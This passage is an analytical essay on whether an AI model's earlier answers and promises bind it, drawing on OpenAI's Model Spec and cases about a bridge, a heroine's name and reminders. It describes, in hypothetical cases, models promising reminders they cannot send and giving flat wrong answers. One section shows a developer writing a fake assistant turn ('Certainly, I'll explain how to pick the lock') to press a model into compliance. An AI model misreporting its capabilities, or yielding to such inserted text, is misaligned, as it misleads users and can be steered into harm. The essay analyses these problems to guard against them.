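Authority here means the power to give instructions. If a model wrote earlier that it would answer any question from now on, that doesn't permit it to break a higher rule. What it has told people can still matter when their requests rely on it. A writer who accepts the name "Marta" and asks for the next chapter is asking for a chapter about Marta, and her request does have authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version of the Model Spec explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. On this approach, the model keeps the name because the writer wants it to, whoever suggested it.

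The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes honesty and transparency as one of its five basic values. Newsroom America summarises this as meaning that the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain of. A flat "no" sampled with a probability of 0.4 hardly meets this standard, even before anyone finds the toll record. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under a new section on human oversight, the model should remain correctable and make errors and risks visible.

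The principles are also relevant to promises. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a section added in August called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An assistant that promises a reminder it can't send isn't being clear about its capabilities or its limits.

Anthropic's corresponding document is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. The difference may matter little in the bridge case, since a model with an honest character would presumably admit the mistake, just as a rule would require. Either way, the principle is a lasting feature of the model, but the model can act on that principle without a lasting belief about the bridge.

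OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Principles can help there but can't supply the details of a particular commitment. A model that loses the transcript may still be honest and considerate, but it has no record that the heroine is called Marta or that the user expects a reminder at nine.

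Models also do not always follow their developers' published principles. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Yang and Jia's results suggest that training can make models admit mistakes more often, but they tested the trained models on the same kinds of questions used in training.

The Model Spec includes public commitments that OpenAI, rather than the model, has to keep. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of OpenAI's promise never to use system messages (the company's hidden instructions to the model) to deliberately compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. Users can hold OpenAI to this promise regardless of what its models believe or say about it.

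### An altered transcript

Suppose Anna's assistant tells her "yes", but the app's developer changes the stored answer to "no" before her next message. The model doesn't detect the change when it processes the transcript, since "no" had a probability of 0.4. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* states that developers may send "assistant" messages the model never produced. The application, not the model, also labels the source of each message.

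If the transcript is the public record, the model now has to defend or withdraw a "no" that Anna never read. The record should therefore contain what the listener read, which may require a copy that the developer can't edit, such as Anna's own screenshot. This fits the idea that people may hold a speaker to what they have relied on, because Anna could only have relied on the "yes".

Suppose a developer writes "Certainly, I'll explain how to pick the lock" into the assistant's turn and then asks the model to keep its promise. The model made no such promise, though it may be unable to tell that the developer wrote the words. If its earlier messages have no authority, it doesn't need to know who wrote them. It can decide whether to give the explanation as if the developer had just asked for the first time.

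Words inserted into a model's output can still create an obligation if someone else receives them. In their experiment, Wei and colleagues wrote the promise to Alice themselves so that it would be identical in every run, then judged the models by whether they kept it. That seems fair because, within the story, Alice read the promise in the company chat and planned around it. If a company's software adds "I'll remind you on Friday" to a reply and the user reads it, she should get her reminder, even though the model never produced the sentence.

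### The four kinds on five cases

| Case | Public record | Stability across draws | Stored promise | Standing principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model said "no" about the bridge, and the user has the toll record | defend the "no" or openly withdraw it | nothing to withdraw, since most draws say "yes" | does not apply | admit the mistake |
| The model called the heroine Marta | keep the name or announce a change | no commitment to either name | applies only if the model promised to keep the name | do what the writer wants |
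| The model promised a reminder | the promise stands, but nothing sends the reminder | the model would promise again, but nothing sends the reminder | send it unless the user releases the model | promise only what the software can do |
| A developer changed Anna's "yes" to "no" | answer for the "yes" that she read | the change makes no difference | does not apply, unless the altered text was a promise | the inserted word has no authority |
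| Anna heard "yes" and Ben heard "no" | a separate record for each | the same commitment to both, or none | does not apply | be honest with both |

None of the four gives a satisfactory answer in every row, but they can be combined because they are useful at different times. Stability across draws helps most before the model answers. Suppose the system samples its answer about the bridge ten times and gives a flat answer only if at least eight samples agree. Otherwise, it says the bridge was probably complete, or probably not, and adds that it isn't sure. The chance of a flat "no" falls from 40% to about 1%, and the chance that Anna and Ben get flat answers that contradict each other falls from 48% to 0.4%.

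The system needs about ten times as much computation for this, and it still answers without hedging when the model is consistently wrong. It also has to recognise which questions have a right answer. If a writer asks for a name for her heroine and the model is equally likely to choose "Marta" or "Ines", either name would fail the test nearly every time, but the writer doesn't want to hear that her heroine is probably called Marta. Some questions are harder to classify. A traveller who asks which of two hotels to book may take an arbitrary pick for a well-founded recommendation, so the model should tell her if it has no real preference.

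Once the user has read an answer, the system should rely on the public record instead of drawing a new sample every time the question comes up. It should reconsider when someone offers evidence or when the model notices a mistake, and then tell the user what has changed. For the name, the record is enough by itself, provided it is still available when the chat becomes too long for the model's context.

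A promise needs both a stored entry and a principle. Wei and colleagues' results support this, since the models' own records reliably preserved the wrong cancellations until the models were given a policy specifying whose statements counted. The principle should also require the model to use the tool that will carry out a promise before making it.

The four can still conflict. Suppose the assistant promises Ben that it will email his leaflet to two hundred people on Friday. On Thursday, someone shows it the toll record. The stored promise requires it to send the leaflet, but honesty counts against spreading a claim it now has good reason to think is false. It should tell Ben about the toll record and ask whether he still wants to send the leaflet, rather than send it without comment or quietly drop the promise. The promise was made to Ben, so he can release the assistant from it. If he insists,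 whether the assistant may refuse depends on the principles, and if it is going to refuse, it should tell him before Friday.

A similar arrangement could help Ben even if he never reopened his conversation. A museum that uses the assistant could store with each factual answer a promise to send a correction if the museum learns the answer was wrong. When Anna produced the toll record, the museum's software would search for conflicting answers, find Ben's and send him a correction. The model would not need to remember him. But the museum would have to keep his address and his question, which he may not want. Someone would also have to check Anna's document first, because a single forgery could trigger false corrections to everyone who had asked about the bridge.
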